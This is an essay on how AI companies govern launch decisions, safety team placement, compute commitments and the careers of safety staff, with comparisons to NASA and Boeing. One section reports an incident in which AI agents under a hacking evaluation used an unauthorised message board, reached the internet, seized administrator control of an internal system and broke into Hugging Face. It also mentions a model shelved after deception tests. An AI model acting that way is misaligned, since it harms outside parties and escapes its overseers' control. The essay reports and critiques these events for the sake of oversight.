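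The episode in India shows that when a product team can start a test without asking, it can treat approval as paperwork to finish later. Choosing a different committee won't fix this, but a company could prevent it with a technical lock that keeps its servers from running a new model for customers until the required people have recorded their approval.

### Advice, a veto or two signatures

In an advisory design, safety staff make a recommendation and an executive decides, as at OpenAI. If a named safety officer has a veto, the launch goes ahead unless that officer stops it. If two signatures are required, the launch goes ahead only after both the executive and the safety officer agree, which is similar to Anthropic's procedure.

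A safety officer can stop a launch if she has a veto or if the launch requires her signature as well as someone else's. The two rules differ when she hasn't responded because she is unsure, away, or has had the file for only an hour. The company can then release the model if she only has a veto, but must wait if it needs her signature.

Under the advisory design, the head of safety tells the chief executive that the disputed test result probably means the model has crossed the threshold. He weighs that probability against six weeks of lost sales and releases the model. Commercial pressure influences his decision openly, since it is his job to weigh it. It can also influence the safety advice earlier and less visibly. If the head of safety has lost her last three arguments, she may describe this result as "close to the threshold" and save her influence for a clearer case.

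A veto shifts the pressure to her, because she has to decide whether two disputed runs justify stopping a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. If she stops it and is wrong, she alone is blamed, but if she lets it through and it causes harm, she shares the blame with everyone else who let it through. She is likely to use the veto only in clear cases, and this case isn't clear. The vice-president can also make the veto irrelevant by settling on 17.5% before the file reaches her.

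If the launch needs her signature, she can decline to sign until someone shows her that the model is below the line, without having to claim that it is dangerous. She asks for 400 more attempts on a correctly configured network, and the model succeeds in 70, again 17.5%. The 95% confidence interval is narrower than before, at about 14% to 22%, but still includes the line. More testing won't settle the tester's original objection either, because real networks contain mistakes.

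If a release needs signatures from both the chief executive and the head of safety, pressure on her takes the form of bargaining. For example, he proposes a release to 500 selected customers, and she signs for that. If he can also replace her next month with someone more obliging, her signature is a formality.

Some invented figures illustrate the drawbacks of each design. Suppose a company has 20 launches with borderline results. The head of safety is satisfied with eight, objects to four and is unsure about the other eight. Seven of the models actually exceed the risk threshold: one she was satisfied with, three she objected to and three she was unsure about. Each delay lasts six weeks. Under the advisory design, the chief executive accepts two of her four objections, both of them correct.

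| Design | Launches delayed | False alarms | Weeks lost to false alarms | Models over the line released without delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Veto | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Two signatures | 12 | 6 | 36 | 1 |

On these figures, the veto stops only one more dangerous launch than advice does, because most of the dangerous launches are ones the head of safety is unsure about. The two-signature rule stops six of the seven but also raises six false alarms. Thirty-six weeks of delay over 20 launches is very little if the threshold marks a real chance of thousands of deaths, but it is a lot for a company in a race, and executives who keep facing such delays will look for a less cautious co-signatory.

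A deadline would limit the delay. For example, the head of safety could have three weeks and one further round of tests before an unresolved case goes to the board with both opinions in writing. The company could also require two signatures only for models near a serious threshold and rely on advice for minor updates. Someone other than the product's manager should then decide which updates are minor.

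### Three lines of defence

Whichever design a company chooses, somebody has to check that people follow it. Banks and other regulated businesses often divide the work into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take risks as part of their jobs, such as traders. The second is specialists who set limits and who monitor and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board so that the managers it examines don't control the findings.

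*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, applies the three-lines model to AI companies. Research and product teams are the first line, risk and compliance specialists are the second, and an internal audit team is the third. Schuett argues that this arrangement could reveal risks that nobody is responsible for and close those gaps, make risk management more effective, and give directors a source of information besides the executives they oversee.

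In the invented company, the engineers are in the first line and the tester is in the second. The auditor would not rule on the two disputed runs. A year later, she might check how often managers excluded runs from the last ten launches after seeing the results, and whether the exclusions always helped the model pass. That would expose generous interpretation, which is almost impossible to detect from the file of a single launch.

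Safety teams don't fit neatly into the three lines of defense model, because many of them also build protections. An engineer who designs a filter is in the first line. If she also certifies that the filter is good enough, there is no second line, whatever her department is called.

In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. An AI company that copied this structure could easily have the same problems.

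Few AI companies have even written such an arrangement down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies led by the research group SaferAI, gave overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75% on governance, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The assessment offers one possible explanation, which is that companies can take governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be invented. If so, companies have less excuse for scoring low on governance than on risk analysis.

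The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

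These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices but little in writing scores badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The assessment also found that many frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. OpenAI's framework is unusually clear about this, and it gives the safety specialists neither power.

### Who could stop the Hugging Face test

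OpenAI's formal procedure deals mainly with launches, but in the summer of 2026 the decision that mattered was whether to stop a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking evaluation, weeks after staff had seen signs of trouble.

The first known warning came in late May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A group the company describes only as "an internal team" noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping the evaluation was not required.

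Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, which would make the decision theirs. If they only gave advice, someone else decided, and OpenAI has not said who.

On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They shut it down, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

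OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Another internal alert followed on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later.

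The June judgement is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because the agents were there to hack, so signs of hacking on the network may not have looked like an emergency. But stopping the evaluation for a false alarm would have wasted only some computing time and perhaps a few days of work, whereas delaying a launch can lose a company weeks of sales. It would therefore make sense to let any responder stop a test run and to require a second person's approval before it restarts.

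OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it alerts don't respond. These promises suggest that authority had been unclear. The blog post is franker about this than the technical report published the same day. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" led to a quicker response, and in the post that they "should have".

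OpenAI also doesn't say who ordered the later pause in training. It writes that "we" implemented the pause and moved staff to security and safety work. According to the technical report, the SAG and the SSC took part in reviewing the investigation and the repairs, but that doesn't establish that either of them asked for the pause. The pause shows that OpenAI would stop expensive training after a public failure, but the evidence from June gives little reason to think its safety staff could have made it do so then.

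METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can't settle these questions because it was about the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning in May. OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope.

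OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings. Its access to more than a thousand transcripts was an advance in outside scrutiny, but an audit of the June decision would require interviews with the on-call staff and the people they advised.

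### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after the model did poorly in internal tests of alignment and deception. The cancellation is the strongest public evidence that such results can reach OpenAI's leaders and outweigh the commercial case for release.

It is less clear whose authority prevailed. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the test results, but under the Preparedness Framework the decision belonged to the chief executive or his delegate. The framework sets no general alignment score that a model must reach before release, and it treats deception mainly as a reason to doubt a dangerous model's safeguards. Leadership may have followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, taken Jain's advice directly or reached the same view on its own.

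There were other reasons for caution, and a safety team has more influence at such times. The company had just been through the Hugging Face incident, and according to Axios, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company about it in August.

One cancelled release also can't show how often OpenAI's leadership overrules the Safety Advisory Group. The company has committed to documenting the group's decisions, so it should be able to count the launches the group reviewed, the times it recommended against release or asked for stronger safeguards, and the times the leadership overruled it. Publishing those three numbers each year would not reveal technical secrets, and it would let outsiders judge how much weight the leadership gives the group's advice.

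## Placing the safety team: reporting lines, budget and computing power

Every release decision depends on test results, and tests run on the same chips as training. In the invented company, the head of safety asked for 400 more attempts on the simulated network, while the researchers wanted those chips for the next model. Who gets them depends largely on where the company has put her team. A company has four main options, which it can combine.

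| Placement | What the team learns early | What it can refuse | Who can cut its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety division | Little, unless it has a right to see models during training | To certify a model, since nobody who built it manages the team | Chief executive |
| Team inside research | How a model behaves in training, before there is a launch date | Little that the head of research wants done | Head of research, who needs the same chips |
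| Specialists in product teams | Which features are coming and how customers use them | Their own part of the work | Product manager, who has a launch date to meet |
| Head who reports to the chief executive or the board | What her own staff find and other managers choose to tell her | To endorse a launch, with a direct route to people who can stop it | The chief executive, or the board if it sets her budget itself |

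A safety team that works closely with the builders learns more but finds it harder to refuse than a more distant team would. Suppose the invented company starts training a model in January. A tester who sits with the researchers may hear in February that the model has begun to exploit mistakes in its exercises. A tester in a separate division may not see the model until May, with twelve days left, but the people who built it don't write her annual assessment. Reporting to the board is less safe than it sounds, because directors meet only a few times a year, while managers can reassign chips every week.

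### OpenAI's promise of 20%

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company's Superalignment research team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team was unusually well connected, as Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, was then a board member and chief scientist as well as a co-founder. OpenAI also dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, in practice time on specialised chips.

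The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. They said its computing power came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and neither OpenAI nor the two executives responded to him. But Leike had also written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

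Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. Another said it had existed since the team began. The sources told Kahn that with Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. If so, the company's public commitment had come to depend on Sutskever's influence.

The Superalignment team's claim on the chips was weaker than it may have looked, because OpenAI had not promised them all to that team. It had promised them for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", with the new team as its main bet and many other teams contributing. Five US senators later asked, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether OpenAI would honour its commitment and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy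 officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The next day Altman wrote of at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. Within thirteen months, the purpose had widened from one research problem to safety work of any kind, and Altman no longer tied the amount to what the company had secured by July 2023.

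The size of the promise depends heavily on how its wording is read. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year of its promise, and its supply doubles annually to 200, 400 and 800, for a total of 1,500 over four years. If safety gets a fifth of the original supply every year, it receives 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it gets a fifth of the original supply once, spread over the four years, it receives 20 units, or 1.3%. A fifth of everything would be 300 units. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned which reading applied, or whether most of the chips might arrive only in the fourth year. That year ends in July 2027, so on the last reading OpenAI is not yet late.

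Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argues that OpenAI could once have given a fifth of its computing power to safety but couldn't keep doing so as capital costs and competition grew. This would explain why a company might regret promising a fifth of all its computing power. It is less convincing for a promise tied to the July 2023 supply, because the amount promised becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows.

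A promise of computing power therefore needs a measurable amount, such as hours on a named type of chip, and should state which work qualifies. Otherwise a company can meet it by relabelling other work as safety. For example, the automatic monitoring that OpenAI extended in August 2026 would seem to count as a safety effort under Altman's wording, although it isn't research on controlling future systems. The promise also needs delivery dates, preferably one each quarter, because chips that arrive in the last year are too late for experiments that researchers needed to run in the first year.

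Finally, someone who doesn't compete for the chips has to be able to read the allocation records. OpenAI may soon have suitable people. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said in October 2026 that they were completing contracts with outside safety assessors. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, urged the company to go through with the plan. It is not yet public whether the assessors will see how OpenAI divides up its chips.

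### From Superalignment to a merged safety department

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop", and they emphasised testing models in development over theorising about future ones. But reassigned staff don't always stay. By August 2024, departures had left only about 16 people working on AGI safety, according to Daniel Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2024).

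OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. A month earlier, OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team, mainly to explain the company's purpose to its staff and the public. It closed that team in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July, Gizmodo reported.

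Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* describes these closures and Superalignment's as stages in the dismantling of OpenAI's work on long-term risk. The pattern is real, but the teams did different work. Neither AGI Readiness nor Mission Alignment had testing models before release as its main job, so when OpenAI closed them it lost advice but no step in its launch procedure.

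OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 affected the people who test models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had led alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over the post on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

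The safety teams now report through Jain and Glaese to Chen. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* treats this chain as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. One advantage of the arrangement is that Glaese has a background in alignment, which helps her understand a bad result. But when a safety test and a training run need the same chips, both requests end up with Chen, whose main job is to produce better models.

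### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its share offering, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

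An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI gave ETV Bharat the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on August 18. She added that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

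The dispute is over whether a Preparedness team still exists. Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and Constantin treats it as undisputed that these leaders sit within existing teams. She also found no sign that anybody had lost a job, although Engadget reported "staff cuts". Adnkronos adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to concentrate on AI that improves itself, so he appears to have moved from overseeing all the dangers to working on one.

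Neither account makes clear who combines the specialists' findings. Constantin concluded that no single team has the whole picture any longer. OpenAI says Jain does, and the Safety Advisory Group should still receive the test reports. Combining the findings matters because a model could fall just short of the thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement. Each specialist might clear it, but someone who saw both results would worry that it could break out of its test environment and then improve itself. To avoid missing such combined risks, a company could name one person to write the overall assessment and provide the staff to do it.

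OpenAI later broke up its robotics unit in much the same way, moving the researchers under Chen and the applied and hardware specialists under Brockman. The company evidently merges teams for reasons unrelated to safety, so the August change need not reflect hostility to safety work. But reporting to Chen matters more for safety researchers than for robotics researchers, because safety researchers may have to tell him that his next model isn't ready.

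### The arguments for integration and independence

Chen argued for integration by telling staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A safety team brought in at the end can find a problem, but by then the researchers have made most of the choices that caused it. In 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment separate might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

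The events of that summer give Chen some support. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one team's warning had gone weeks without reaching the leaders responsible for incident response. This failure of coordination happened before the merger could have made much difference, since Wired reported the merger only a day before the break-in began.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, critics of the merger want a counterweight to the people whose job is to make models more capable. Borderline results show the need for one. Suppose that the tester and the engineers in the invented company both answer to the vice-president of research. He hears two interpretations of the disputed runs, and accepting one of them would delay his work by six weeks. He can settle the matter himself, and the chief executive may never learn of the disagreement. With separate reporting lines, the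 disagreement would have to go to someone above both lines. Chen's promise of a role in shaping decisions doesn't address this, because it gives safety staff influence but no power to refuse.

Still, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after it put safety under research, so that arrangement evidently doesn't prevent bad results from reaching the company's leaders.

Other companies also mix these placements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, so one person oversees compliance and helps lead the research. In 2025 the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, was in the policy division, separate from the teams that build models. Google DeepMind's main technical team for AGI safety is inside the research organisation and had Shane Legg as executive sponsor in 2024. A separate group handles responsibility. Meta broke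 up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into its generative AI group, but said it would keep investing in safe development. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI said it intended to name an owner for each kind of risk, which resembles OpenAI's arrangement of August 2026. These arrangements don't show who can reduce the teams' computing power.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

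NASA tried to separate safety from production after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing at launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle's safety staff depended for resources on the programme they oversaw and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. Cost and schedule could therefore influence the staff's judgement without anyone intending it.

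The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Managers working to a launch date could then no longer grant themselves exceptions. NASA set up a version under its chief engineer, then replaced it within a few years with a system that covered engineering, safety and health across its centres. Programme managers still ran their programmes, but a technical authority who disagreed with a manager could take the dispute as far as NASA's administrator.

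In 2005, a task group monitoring NASA's return to flight concluded that the agency had met the recommendation on reorganisation, though it required only a detailed plan before the next flight. Seven members of the group added a separate statement arguing that weaknesses in leadership and analysis persisted.

A harder test came before the launch of Discovery in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men recorded their objections but didn't press them further. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The new arrangement gave Scolese and O'Connor no veto, but Griffin had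 to overrule two senior officials by name, and neither of them depended on the shuttle programme for his budget.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing also changed its reporting lines after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Its engineers had reported mainly to their business unit's managers and secondarily to the chief engineer. In September 2019, after a board committee's review, the company made the chief engineer their main superior. It also created a safety organisation whose head reported to both the chief engineer and a new board committee.

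Pressure on engineers had been growing before the crashes. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who checked designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, congressional investigators reported in 2020.

In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found only partial improvement at Boeing. It described a disconnect over safety culture between senior management and the rest of the company. Boeing had already reorganised the unit that carries out the government's checks, and the panel judged that this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

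A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed it for a repair, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held it in place. A new reporting line for design engineers was unlikely to prevent this mistake.

### What an AI company could copy

AI companies differ from NASA and Boeing in several ways that limit the comparison. NASA's technical authority could refuse to waive a requirement because the requirement was written down, and Boeing's engineers worked under a regulator that could ground the aircraft. A head of safety at an AI company, however independent, may have only a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" to enforce. Her team's work is also harder to separate from production, since much alignment research makes the product more useful as well as safer, and the people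 training a model may be the best able to recognise deception in it. A company could also give the team a new superior and a protected payroll but still deny it chips, a problem that engineers reviewing the shuttle did not face.

One compromise would keep the testers beside the researchers, with access to models during training, but have somebody outside research control their budget. The board could reserve a number of chip-hours each quarter for the head of safety to spend without asking Chen's equivalent. Testing may not need many. If each of the 400 extra attempts in the invented case took eight chips two hours, they would use 6,400 chip-hours, which a company with 100,000 chips uses in less than four minutes. A shortage of chips would therefore be a weak reason for a research head to refuse such a request. Research on controlling future systems can need far more, and the board would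 have to decide how much training to give up for it.

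## Hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal of safety staff

If the head of safety has her own chips, she can order the 400 extra attempts, but whether her testers report the results frankly also depends on who controls their careers. A manager can pressure a tester to keep quiet without ordering it, by passing her over for promotion, giving the next interesting model to someone else or delaying her paper. The manager can have an ordinary reason each time.

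### Reviews, projects and what counts as impact

In the invented company, the tester's manager has to describe her impact in an annual review. A colleague who helped four models reach customers can list four launches, while the tester can list one disputed result and perhaps a six-week delay. If she was right, the harm she prevented never happened, so she can't point to it.

People in related jobs have described this problem for years. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 who worked at 19 organisations on "responsible AI", meaning efforts to keep AI products from being unfair or otherwise harmful. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on work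 that brought in revenue.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on observation of industry workshops and training, and on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but promotions on product teams depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving the company's main metrics. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations made the ethics staff's work harder, and one intern had three bosses in three months. A new boss may free a tester from a hostile manager, or may leave nobody who understood her objection to write her performance review.

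A company could instead reward testers for the number of problems they find, but testers would then have a reason to report trivial ones. Relying on numbers also favours some kinds of evidence over others. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that the authority of quantified methods makes it easier to dismiss what people know from experience. A fairer review would need someone who knows the work to judge whether another competent tester, reading the same logs at the time, could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

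Project assignments are harder to challenge than bad reviews, because employees rarely have a right to a particular project. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. These staff often had to find product teams willing to work with them, so they had to stay on good terms with the people whose products they examined. One team was brought in three months before an important launch and told that it didn't matter what they found. Several interviewees still thought product managers should make the final decision, and saw their own job as supplying information. Even testers who don't want a veto need to be able to report bad results without being denied good projects afterwards.

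Hiring shapes a safety team before any dispute begins. A company may reasonably avoid candidates who think it shouldn't exist, but if the head of product helps choose the testers, they will probably share his view of acceptable risk. A company can also get rid of a contractor without dismissing her, by letting her contract run out. Five of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were contractors or volunteers.

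### Who approves publication

Researchers build their reputations on published work, so a company that controls publication also influences how easily they can find another job. Some control is necessary because a paper on dangerous capabilities could help an attacker, and other papers could reveal trade secrets or customers' data. But a company can also use that control to suppress findings that are merely embarrassing.

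In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Miles Brundage, a senior specialist at OpenAI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in 2024. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but said the constraints had become too much for him.

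A safer procedure for reviewing papers would list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as security and personal data, and leave out reputation. It would also set a deadline, because a paper loses much of its value if it misses its conference, even if the company never formally refuses it. Reviewers who refuse a paper could give written reasons to someone outside the product's reporting line.

### What an objection can cost

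Shares that AI companies grant their staff usually vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. Employees who lose their jobs normally give up their unvested shares, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements could put even vested shares at risk.

Suppose the tester has $1.5 million in unvested shares. If the company dismisses her, a new employer will give her $600,000 in shares to replace them, and she will lose $100,000 in pay between jobs. Dismissal would therefore cost her $1 million. She thinks pressing her objection would raise her chance of dismissal over the next year from 2% to 7%, which has an expected cost of $50,000. She also sees a 30% chance that the objection will delay her promotion by a year, at a cost of $150,000. That adds $45,000, bringing the expected cost of her objection to $95,000.

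Under protected tenure, the company could dismiss her only for serious reasons that someone other than her managers had confirmed. Suppose this cuts the added risk of dismissal from five percentage points to one. The company could also let her keep $500,000 of her unvested shares if it dismissed her, and have a separate panel decide promotions.

| Arrangement | Added risk of dismissal | Loss if dismissed | Risk of delayed promotion | Expected cost of objecting |
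|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 5 points | $1.0 million | 30% | $95,000 |
| Protected tenure | 1 point | $1.0 million | 30% | $55,000 |
| Tenure and some shares kept | 1 point | $0.5 million | 30% | $50,000 |
| The same, with a separate promotion panel | 1 point | $0.5 million | 10% | $20,000 |

Tenure alone removes less than half of the cost, because a manager can still hold back her promotion. Once she has tenure, the promotion panel reduces the cost much further, and letting her keep some shares makes little difference. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a delayed promotion is much more likely than dismissal.

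A rising share price increases the cost of objecting. If her unvested shares double in value to $3 million and the new employer's offer stays the same, dismissal costs her $2.5 million, and objecting without protection costs $170,000. But a colleague who has already sold $5 million of vested shares can afford to lose the job. A public share offering could therefore make long-serving staff more willing to object and recent recruits more cautious.

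An average also understates the risk for someone who couldn't bear the worst outcome. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns at work. Savings or supportive parents made it easier for engineers to act on their concerns, while dependants and medical conditions made it harder. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs must quickly find another or leave the United States. A company that sponsors a tester's visa could, at little cost, promise to keep her employed for some months after any dispute.

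### What the interviews can show about safety staff

Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals bore the risk of raising ethical problems because companies had no reliable procedure for raising them. A man they call Dave had started his employer's AI ethics work. He left because he expected that he would one day find a serious fault near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees also thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

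Some engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues fared worse than Dave. When one objected to a feature that could have wrongly denied people flood insurance, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another had a contract that prevented dismissal, but a director told him that his career in the aid sector was more or less over. His case shows a limit of tenure, which doesn't oblige other employers in a small industry to hire the person it protects. But objections sometimes worked. When an engineer refused to rush out a hospital software update and dared his manager to fire him, the company reconsidered.

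These studies can't show how often such things happen. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, and warn against generalizing from their answers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who declined may have been the most frightened, or the most contented, with nothing to report. All four interview studies also rely mainly on employees' accounts, without their managers' side.

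The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, and mostly concern ethics staff or ordinary engineers. Safety staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, are probably harder to replace than those ethics workers were, and some have a written framework to cite. They may also have far more money at stake. Newer research only partly fills the gap. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. They found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, but that staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Most of the evidence came from interviews, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. (Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so they knew the industry from inside but also had an employer in it.)

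*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes people at frontier companies. One was impressed that leaders themselves raised the dangers of self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them. This is evidence against a general ban on talking about risk, but much weaker evidence about the careers of safety staff, since an executive may enjoy discussing the distant future and still resent a tester who delays a launch.

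Money may also affect what staff tell outsiders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists employees' wish to keep their high pay as one reason an outside review might reach false results. Reluctance to act on a moral concern extends beyond AI. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, over half of whom had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. Most said they would turn a blind eye when placed in a compromising position.

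### Four contested departures

Timnit Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She was a leader of its Ethical AI team when, in late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions, including being told who had objected, and wrote that otherwise she would arrange a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and criticised an email in which she had attacked its diversity efforts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said she had submitted the paper one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, a colleague, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

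Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to Axios, she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a security rule while collecting evidence for a complaint.

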